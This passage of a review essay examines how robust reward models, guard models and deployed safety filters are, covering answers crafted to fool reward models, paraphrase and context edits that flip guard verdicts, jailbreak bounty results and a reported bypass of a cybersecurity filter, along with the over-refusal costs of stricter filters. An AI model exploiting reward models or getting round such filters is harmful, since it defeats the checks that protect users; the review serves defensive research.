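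Their comparison of several versions of Crome helps separate the effects of the two ingredients. Versions with both kinds of pairs outperformed one with only the preference pairs, so training for invariance helped. However, the version with unrelated questions did best on the original inputs, while a different version did best on the transformed ones. It used pairs in which the worse answer was rewritten to match the better one's content and the two were labelled a tie. Choosing between good training methods may therefore still involve some trade-off, even if all of them improve on standard training.

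Crome also chose fewer harmful answers than the other reward models when each picked the best of several answers to harmful prompts. It chose refusals to harmless requests about as often as they did, so the improvement did not come simply from favouring refusals.

### Training on answers that fool the model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. When the two disagreed this way, the answer was often bad. Human judges confirmed that the method had fooled three leading reward models in 79% to 100% of sampled cases. Some of the answers that fooled the models had nonsense in the middle.

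They added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each as the worse answer in a pair, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process once. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Scores fell on Chat, from 97.2% to 96.1%, and on Safety, from 85.4% to 85.1%, but rose on the other two parts. The researchers used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each model to keep, so these results are not an independent check that retraining preserved accuracy.

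The benefit was clearer when they trained language models against the scores. Training with the new reward model improved answers for two to three times as many steps before the answers began to deteriorate. It also took three times as much computation. Adding more than about 1,000 of the bad answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar. These experiments concern unusual answers, not small changes to ordinary ones, so they don't directly measure stability.

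Tamber and colleagues tested small changes. Training on paraphrases had barely helped against their search for damaging edits, so they combined four other training methods, which used simple typos, word swaps chosen to raise the score, inserted sentences, and small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the ordinary reward model and the one with combined training, along with each model's average accuracy on unaltered answers.

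| Measure | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered answers | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Success of simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Success of word swaps chosen using the model's derivatives | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Success of word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.4 points in exchange for a large gain in robustness to two kinds of edit and a very small gain for the third. The search could make hundreds of edits to an answer, which may change its meaning, so some of the higher scores may be justified.

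More intense training made the reward model less accurate on unaltered held-out pairs than ordinary training did. Yet a language model trained against its scores produced better answers, according to an AI judge, than one trained against the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on unaltered pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model works under optimisation. Size did not predict robustness either, since the 3-billion-parameter version of another reward model was generally harder to fool than the 1-billion and 8-billion versions.

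*HARVE* (2026) edits a trained reward model without retraining it. Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of internal features h, with weights w. The method compares good answers with matched answers that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in which their features differ, and removes those directions from w. If w is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first feature, the new weights are (0, 4), and that feature no longer affects the score. On eight reward models, this made such exploits less effective and preserved general performance. The edit is safe only if the removed directions carry little information about quality, because the new score ignores all differences along them.

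## Controlled tests of guard models and text filters

A guard model's score matters mainly for the verdict it leads to, so researchers often test stability by changing texts and counting how many verdicts flip. They usually try a sample of changes instead of searching for the worst one, so their results don't come with the guarantees that certified text classifiers offer.

### How often paraphrases flip a verdict

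Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models that judge a chatbot's answers: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model answered prompts from a hate-speech dataset, paraphrased its own answers, and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. Each guard model then scored the answers and the remaining paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold between safe and unsafe.

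The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. Pinneri and Louizos calculate it separately for three bands of the original score. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate was 50% for confidently unsafe answers (scores up to 0.25), 83% for ambiguous answers, and 0.25% for confidently safe answers (scores of 0.75 or more). For the other five models, it was 36% to 75% in the unsafe band and below 1% in the safe band.

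An answer counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the label, so the rate rises with the number of paraphrases per answer. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of flipping the label, an answer with ten paraphrases would have a 40% chance of counting as flipped.

The bands also differ greatly in size. Pinneri and Louizos report only percentages, but some of these allow an estimate of the number of answers. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on 59.09% of all the answers it had scored below 0.5. The smallest group that could produce this figure is 22 answers, with 13 changed verdicts. For confidently safe answers, one reported rate is 0.05%, which requires at least 1,800 answers. The 50% may therefore represent 11 answers or fewer, and the 0.25% at least five.

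This imbalance could explain much of the asymmetry. Suppose a guard model classifies 2,000 harmless answers and wrongly flags ten of them because of an unlucky choice of words. Most of those ten would pass if reworded, so the flip rate among flagged answers would be very high, although the model classifies 99.5% of the answers correctly. These flips would be corrections, but if the flagged answers were really harmful, the same flips would be misses. Without human labels for these answers, the flip rate can't distinguish the two cases.

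Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but the second sentence lets authorised people in. When Pinneri and Louizos checked their AI judge against human ratings of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised this to 92% but discarded most of the genuine paraphrases.

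Another problem with the bands is that they depend on the scale of the scores. Pinneri and Louizos divided each score's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant of up to 5. A constant of 5 moves a score of 0.02 to 0.31, from the unsafe band to the ambiguous one. No score crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same, yet the average of the three flip rates for the smaller ShieldGemma fell from 35% to 1%. Splitting the answers into two groups at the threshold, instead of into bands, avoids this problem.

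### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer the same score. This needs no human labels, but it does require a way to choose that score. When they used the average, flips became rare because the models drifted towards classifying everything as safe, and accuracy fell. Their preferred method usually sets the target below the middle of the scores, which favours flagging. It sets a higher target only when a few scores are much lower than the rest.

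The table shows the results of the preferred method. Accuracy comes from BeaverTails, a separate set of answers with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Flagged answers that flip | Passed answers that flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
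| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

Flagged answers became more likely to stay flagged in all six models, but passed answers became more likely to flip in five of them. The total number of flips may have risen, because far more answers pass than are flagged. For Llama Guard 3 8B, flips among passed answers rose from 0.5% to 1.6% of 1,800 answers. That adds about 19 flips, more than the 13 that the original model may have had among flagged answers.

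The same pattern appeared with styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips among answers confidently rated unsafe fell for all six models, while flips among those confidently rated safe rose for three. Training seems to have made the models more consistent and more likely to flag answers.

Even so, accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points in five models and barely changed in the sixth. This is better than the result of the paraphrase penalty for reward models, which lost accuracy on unaltered answers. But accuracy can rise even when false alarms increase, if misses fall by more. The ShieldGemma results are also weak evidence, because both models stayed below the 50% accuracy that guessing would give.

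### Harmless documents around a question

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and a guard model may then receive the documents along with the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdict. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions and added to each one the five Wikipedia passages that best matched its words. Five models classified the questions with and without the passages. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the other two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards.

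The passages flipped an average of 10.9% of verdicts, with a range of 3% to 24% depending on the model. On average, 72% of a model's flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful questions the models missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict on about 24 of every 100 harmful questions, newly missing about 22 and newly catching about two.

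She and her colleagues also had the models judge 54,179 answers that eight language models had written to these questions. Adding the passages to the question flipped 8.4% of verdicts, although the answer stayed the same. The researchers checked 150 of these flips by hand, and 64% were new errors.

The length of the added text doesn't seem to be the main cause, because one passage caused most of the flips and further passages added few. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips. They caused fewer than relevant passages did for three of the five models judging questions, and more for the other two.

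On 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, adding the passages flipped about 14% of verdicts, but only a third of those flips were new errors, so the false-positive rate fell. She and colleagues suggest that encyclopaedic text pushes the models towards "safe" whatever the question, which would be similar to raising the threshold. If so, an operator could recover some of the lost detection by setting the threshold on questions that already include documents. This would not fix all the errors, because some harmless questions were newly flagged and some harmful ones newly passed.

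Telling the five models to ignore the passages reduced flips for three of them when they judged questions and for all five when they judged answers. But for four of the five, new errors made up a larger share of the remaining flips on harmful questions.

### Rewording a request to an agent

Guard models for AI agents read the user's request, the agent's actions so far and its proposed next step, then decide whether to block that step. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 steps. They changed only the wording of the request, using typos, rewrites by a language model in four styles, and a paraphrase by a person. They kept the proposed step and its label fixed.

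As a control for rewording, the study also measured how often a guard changed its verdict when only the spacing changed. GPT-oss-120B did so 12.7% of the time, partly because hosted models can give different answers to the same input. After subtracting the control rate, English rewording changed each general-purpose model's verdicts by an average of 1.4 percentage points or less. The guard most affected by rewording, a specialised model called ShieldAgent, changed 3.5 points more verdicts than in its control. Translating the request had a larger effect than rewording it on every guard that showed any effect.

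She and her colleagues did not run such a control. Still, random variation between two runs should produce about as many corrections as new errors, so the 72% share of new errors suggests the documents had a real effect.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the steadiest guard in the rewording test, with no verdicts changed under any rewording. It also gave the same verdict on every step when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request. It could evidently reach its verdicts from the record of the agent's actions alone, so its stability shows little about how well it would interpret a reworded request when the verdict depended on that request.

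### Small changes that alter the meaning

Other tests change a word that matters, as in the chicken sentences. In one example, *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) pairs a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge with the question "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?"

*XSTest* is the usual test of whether guard models detect such changes. *Exstill* (2026) reports F1 scores between 89.0 and 94.9 on it for six current guards, so they label most of its prompts correctly. Guards that seem equally good at finding harm can still differ greatly in false alarms. In the same comparison, Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, with overall F1 scores within one point of Polyglot's, flagged more than twice as many.

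Karne measured the detection and false-positive rates of one guard model and two fine-tuned versions of it at different thresholds. Each cell gives the detection rate on 105 harmful requests that the protected model had answered, followed by the false-positive rate on the safe prompts in *XSTest*.

| False positives on everyday prompts | Original guard | First fine-tuned version | Second fine-tuned version |
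|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% / 0.0% | 47% / 0.3% | 60% / 0.0% |
| 1% | 24% / 0.4% | 89% / 9.4% | 88% / 4.8% |
| 5% | 62% / 8.0% | 96% / 32.7% | 96% / 17.7% |
| 10% | 68% / 11.2% | 98% / 46.1% | 97% / 25.8% |

Within each column of the table, catching more harmful requests means flagging more safe ones that resemble them, but this tradeoff is much better in some columns than in others. The original guard flags 8% of the *XSTest* prompts when it detects 62% of harmful requests, while the second fine-tuned version detects 60% without flagging any. At the 1% setting, the two fine-tuned versions detect almost the same share of harmful requests, yet one raises half as many false alarms on *XSTest* as the other. Everyday traffic can also be a misleading test, because a guard that flags 1% of ordinary prompts may flag nearly 10% of the difficult ones.

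For hate speech, the equivalent test is HateCheck, a 2021 set of 3,728 short texts. In 600 of its linked pairs, the two texts have different correct labels, and in another 1,446 they have the same label. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck and on 325 hateful sentence templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. The verdict on a template should be the same for every group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts that the model passes.

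| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% |

Hy4 and MiniMax were almost equally accurate, but Hy4 was more than ten times as likely to change its verdict when the group named in a statement changed. Its misses were concentrated in statements about women. Hy4's miss rate for hateful statements about women was 8.3 percentage points higher than for the same statements about other groups, often because it classed the ones about women as personal dislike. Giving it a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

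Wang and Song also checked whether models judged both members of a linked pair correctly. The share of pairs with two right answers was always within 0.8 percentage points of what independent errors would produce. This is weak evidence against over-invariance, because at such high accuracy the comparison could hardly detect it. A model that judges 96% of texts correctly would get both texts right in 92.2% of pairs with different labels if its errors were independent, and in 92.0% if every error came from giving both texts the same label. The low error rate on these texts is better evidence that current models notice most of the changes in HateCheck.

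### Whether steadier guards pay for it

No study appears to have measured paraphrase flips, small changes of meaning and false alarms together on one set of guard models, though several studies from 2026 come close.

In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote an agent's proposed action in another form, for example as a shell command instead of a structured tool call. A program converted each command back and confirmed that the action was identical. The table covers the guards that judge single steps, except two whose verdicts were too noisy. The last column is the share of verdicts that the shell form changed, minus the share that changed under a control.

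| Guard | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 1% | 0.0 points |
| StepGuard (4B) | 99% | 4% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 8% | 0.6 points |
| TS-Guard (7.6B) | 88% | 8% | 15.6 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 35% | 0.2 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97% | 34% | 1.8 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 28% | 2.6 points |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, StepGuard and Claude Sonnet 5 do well on steadiness, detection and false alarms, so a guard doesn't have to give up one to do well on the others. Qwen 3.8 27B is just as steady but blocks a third of harmless steps, so a guard can also be steady because it blocks too readily.

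StepGuard and TS-Guard make the most useful comparison because the same research group built both. The shell form raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate from 8% to 29% and its detection rate by only 6.6 points, so TS-Guard became worse at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. StepGuard's error rates hardly changed. Its developers had trained it on examples that share a context but differ in the action, which resembles the paired training that helped reward models. False-positive rates rose by 27 to 47 points for the other three specialised guards, which judge whole sequences of actions or plans. Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that they tested only five specialised guards and can't tell which property kept StepGuard's error rates stable.

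The HateCheck results weakly suggest a trade-off. MiniMax, the steadiest of the four models when the group changed, had the lowest balanced accuracy and wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to object to it. But Hy4, the least steady, had the second-lowest balanced accuracy, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, rather than guards, on 2,452 altered versions of 1,181 scenarios. Some alterations removed the danger, so a model that had refused or warned should now help. Others left the appropriate response the same. The paper measured separately whether models changed their responses after the first kind of alteration and kept them after the second.

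Claude Opus 4.6 adapted correctly in 58.4% of the cases where the danger disappeared, the highest share among the eleven models, but it kept its response in only 62.4% of the cases where nothing relevant had changed, the lowest share. Qwen3-VL-235B adapted almost as often, in 55.2% of cases, and kept its response in 81.8%, the highest share. Claude's results alone suggest a conflict between sensitivity and stability, but Qwen's show that an adaptable model can be much better at preserving its responses.

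Li and Liu's adaptation score needs careful interpretation because it depends on a model first recognising a danger and then judging the input safe once the danger is removed. LLaVA-OneVision recognised only 31.5% of the dangerous originals, but in 96.6% of those cases it judged the input safe after the danger was removed. A model that treats almost everything as safe will nearly always get this second judgement right.

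### Size and reasoning

Larger guards don't reliably improve both detection and false positives. On the original requests in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's rewording study, going from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 to the 9-billion one lowered false positives from 37% to 26%, but also lowered detection from 99% to 86%. Going from the smaller to the larger Nemotron Nano likewise lowered false positives from 30% to 17% and detection from 77% to 54%. All the models used the same threshold, so the larger ones may simply have been less prone to block.

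Size also made little difference in two tests of specialised guards. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3Guard on harmful tasks divided into steps. The guards detected between 15.3% and 16.6% of them, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, detected the most. The paper suggests that training data, not capacity, limits these guards. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 for input guards with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, a modest gain for a fivefold increase in size.

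Size had no consistent effect on how often paraphrasing flipped a guard's verdict either. Before the consistency training, verdicts on flagged answers flipped less often with the larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma models than with the smaller ones, but more often with the larger Granite Guardian. The clearest evidence for larger models comes from translation tests. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the request, detection fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Several mid-sized guards instead blocked more harmless steps, and the leading commercial models barely changed.

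Reasoning before judging has helped only a little so far. She et al. repeated their document test with GPT-oss-120B set to reason at length. The share of verdicts that flipped fell by about 0.5 percentage points when the model judged questions and 1.5 points when it judged answers. On harmful questions, a smaller share of the flips were new errors, but the model still missed more of these questions with the documents than without them. GPT-oss-20B often reached its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

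With its reasoning mode switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 was among the steadiest and most accurate guards in the rewording study, so a guard doesn't need extended reasoning to be both steady and accurate. Whether extended reasoning would improve both qualities in a weaker guard is less clear, because She and colleagues tested it only on harmful questions and the answers to them, so their results would not show a rise in false alarms on harmless questions.

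## What deployed filters show

Laboratory tests of guard models use fixed sets of texts, but a deployed filter handles messages from millions of ordinary users and a few people who work hard to get past it. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic published results for the first version in January 2025 and for a redesign in January 2026. Comparing them helps show whether the filters became harder to evade only by refusing more requests.

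### Rules turned into training data

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from written lists of forbidden and permitted subjects, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A language model writes requests and answers on each subject, and software then makes altered copies that keep the meaning, for example by translating or paraphrasing. The classifiers learn which differences matter from the two lists and which to ignore from the altered copies, much like the reward models trained on both kinds of pairs. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals.

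One classifier reads the user's request, and a second reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. A stop can count as a detection even if it comes too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the user would already have seen harmful information.

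### Three refusal rates from one paper

Sharma and colleagues report three very different refusal rates, which belong to different versions of the system.

| Version | Forbidden subject | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | Share of traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved classifiers | CBRN weapons | False-positive rate on production traffic | about 1.74% |
| Improved classifiers | Chemical weapons only | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model | 0.38 points |

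Only the prototype faced a large red-teaming effort, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got all ten test questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine got more than six answered. However, the prototype refused 44% of traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

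Sharma and colleagues then expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of altered text. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only ordinary safety training and 0.5% of the time with the prototype's classifiers. The improved classifiers did better still, and refused about one twenty-fifth as often as the prototype. The red-teamers had aimed those prompts at the prototype, so the comparison favours the newer version. Even so, the large drop in refusals suggests that the prototype was far from any hard limit.

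The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions, which make up little of the overall average. This version refused over 95% of a set of attacks using techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

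Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds by setting limits on false positives and looking for the highest detection rate within them. In separate tests at a fixed false-positive rate, larger classifiers and more training data raised the detection rate, and using more kinds of altered text generally raised it too. As with the CIFAR-10 networks, more resources improved the trade-off.

### The redesign

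*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs, all trained to block help with CBRN weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk finding if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The table shows how much computation each design uses relative to the older design.

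| Design | Computing cost | High-risk findings per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier (final) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of their own rebuilt version of the older design. They contrast the 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, which would mean a drop of almost seven eighths. That comparison is less close, because the 0.38-point figure came from different rules, different classifiers and a different sample of traffic.

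Moving from the first design to the second roughly halved both the rate of findings and the rate of refusals. The final system had the lowest rate of findings but refused more queries than either intermediate design, a difference of about 14 in 100,000. The refusal rates come from different periods, and the final one covers traffic to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025, so the rise may reflect a change in what people asked.

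### Judging the whole exchange

The older design checked answers without looking at the questions. If the recipe filter worked this way, it couldn't tell whether "about 20 hours" answered a question about chilling bread dough, where it is fine, or one about leaving out cooked chicken, where it is dangerous.

In the second design, one classifier reads the request and then the answer as it appears. With the extra context, it can distinguish cases that looked identical before, so it can catch more harmful answers without flagging more harmless ones. This design cost 50% more to run than the older one because a larger model had to read every answer.

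### A first stage that only escalates

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which determines whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but doesn't bother the user. The first threshold can therefore be low enough to produce far more false alarms than users would tolerate as refusals, such as the 92,000 per million in the made-up threshold example.

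The first classifier was about a third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that.

The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage escalates, so it can't catch what the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. If a small change to a harmful exchange causes the small first-stage classifier to miss it, the exchange gets through no matter how accurate the large second-stage classifier is.

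According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks for a subject, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of an attack. SC Media reports that the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5 screens the model's internal activations before a classifier makes the final decision.

### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

In the final design, the first stage is a probe that reads activations the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

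A probe scores every token, so one odd word could stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose the system stops an answer when this average exceeds 0. If one harmless token scores +8 and the 15 around it score −4, the average is −3.25 and the answer continues. If all 16 tokens of a harmful passage score +2, the system stops the answer. But if the average covered 64 tokens, and the other 48 scored −4, it would be −2.5 and the system would miss the harmful passage.

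Their measurements agree with this. With the refusal rate held at 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, attacks succeeded least often with a window of around 16 tokens and more often with much shorter or longer ones. Some smoothing therefore improved detection without increasing false positives, but too much removed the signal.

The probe was also trained with a new method. Two answers may start with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, since one of the two answers ends in harm. The new method gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can give the opening a low score and raise the score when the text turns harmful.

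When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and classifier make somewhat different mistakes. For example, averaging the scores of two copies of the made-up monitor whose errors were fully independent would raise its detection rate at 1% false positives from 95% to more than 99.9%, and its robust detection rate from 75% to 97%.

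Real probes and classifiers share many of their errors, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the combination still clearly beat the probe alone, the classifier alone and a pair of separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that did best on those same exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

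The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even when their thresholds gave equal refusal rates on WildChat. This might partly explain why the final system refuses more often than the intermediate ones. In production, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalations ended in a refusal.

### How much the red-team rates prove

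The final system's rate of 0.0051 findings per thousand queries is based on one finding in about 198,000 queries, from an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The older design had 13 findings in 695,000 queries, and the other two newer designs had two in 226,000 and five in 569,000. If the final system were only as robust as the two-stage design, red-teamers would still get at most one finding about half the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are more robust than the older one. Together they had eight findings in 993,000 queries, and if all four designs were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 5% of the time.

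The conditions also changed between rounds. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers free access instead of limited credits. Free access could lower the rate of findings per query by encouraging people to send more queries. Higher rewards and the sample questions Anthropic also supplied could raise it. The query count also depends on the filter, because it includes only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

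How robust a system appears can depend on who attacks it. In the two-stage system's bounty programme, no one found an attack that got the system to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. No one found a universal jailbreak in the final system's own bounty programme, but that result doesn't show whether the same experts would have found one.

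Some failures occur outside the classifier, where a proof about its scoring function would not apply. One report against the 2025 prototype appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that released text after the classifier had flagged it.

### Fable 5 and the price of a quick fix

A company that has to fix a weakness in its filter within days doesn't have time to redesign it and may have to accept more false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such fix. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging,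 but doesn't say how many more.

This is the clearest reported case in which making a deployed filter more robust also increased its false positives, but it covers only one technique and one fix. Anthropic also argues that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could do too. If so, the technique crossed the filter's boundary but stayed within the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

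The margin makes false positives hard to count. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. The filter should block the first two. The company expects many low-risk requests to pass but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. A programmer whose low-risk request is blocked would call that an error, while Anthropic may consider it an intended result of the margin.

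At launch, the company reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper bound on the share of sessions with false positives. It can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers, which is a share of queries. If a session had 50 queries and each had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 2.5% of sessions would contain a refusal. The Fable 5 figure also covers more subjects.

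People who use the model for specialised work can see much higher diversion rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent results for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to a weaker model, and 22.0% across all tasks. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. Benchmark tasks don't come from attackers, so most of those diversions were probably false positives or fell within the safety margin.

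The same article reports that the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. A large effect on a science test is unsurprising, given how broad the biology filter was at launch. Anthropic has changed the filters since these tests.

Since Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, comparing their scores on harmless tasks is another way to measure how much the safeguards interfere with harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's results for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity filters triggered on unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same pairing, so the comparison can be repeated as the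 filters change.

The evidence on the other side of the trade-off, how well filters stop attacks, is less precise. The Hacker News describes an outside test in which Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when testers tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Neither statement gives a detection rate at a known false-positive rate.

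Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters have a wider safety margin, because the model is more capable, but produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than the filters on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. As with the retrained biology filter, readers would need detection rates for both versions to tell whether the classifier improved or misses more of what it should catch.

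### Misses that leave no record

Production traffic provides little evidence of how many harmful queries a filter catches. Suppose a service receives a million queries, ten of them harmful, and its filter flags 500. If the filter catches nine of the ten, the other 491 flags are false alarms. A filter that catches only one, with the same 491 false alarms, flags 492 queries. Both flag rates round to 0.05%, although the first filter detects 90% of harmful queries and the second detects 10%.

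Checking the queries a filter lets through would hardly help operators estimate how many attacks it catches. In the first case, the filter misses one harmful query, and reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged queries would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Operators therefore estimate detection from attacks they write or pay for, which may differ from real ones. They can count false alarms more easily, by reviewing the 500 flagged queries.

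Outside auditors can send a commercial moderation service harmful and harmless texts with known labels, along with reworded copies, and measure how often it misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones. But they don't see the customers' traffic, and they often don't know the thresholds. Developers who use OpenAI's service, for instance, choose how to act on its scores, so moderation can be strict on one website and lenient on another.

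Companies also have a reason to keep some details private, because those details could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues say they omit parts of their method for security. An outside tester who can only see whether a request passed can't tell a badly trained classifier from a good one with a high threshold.

### Matching known images

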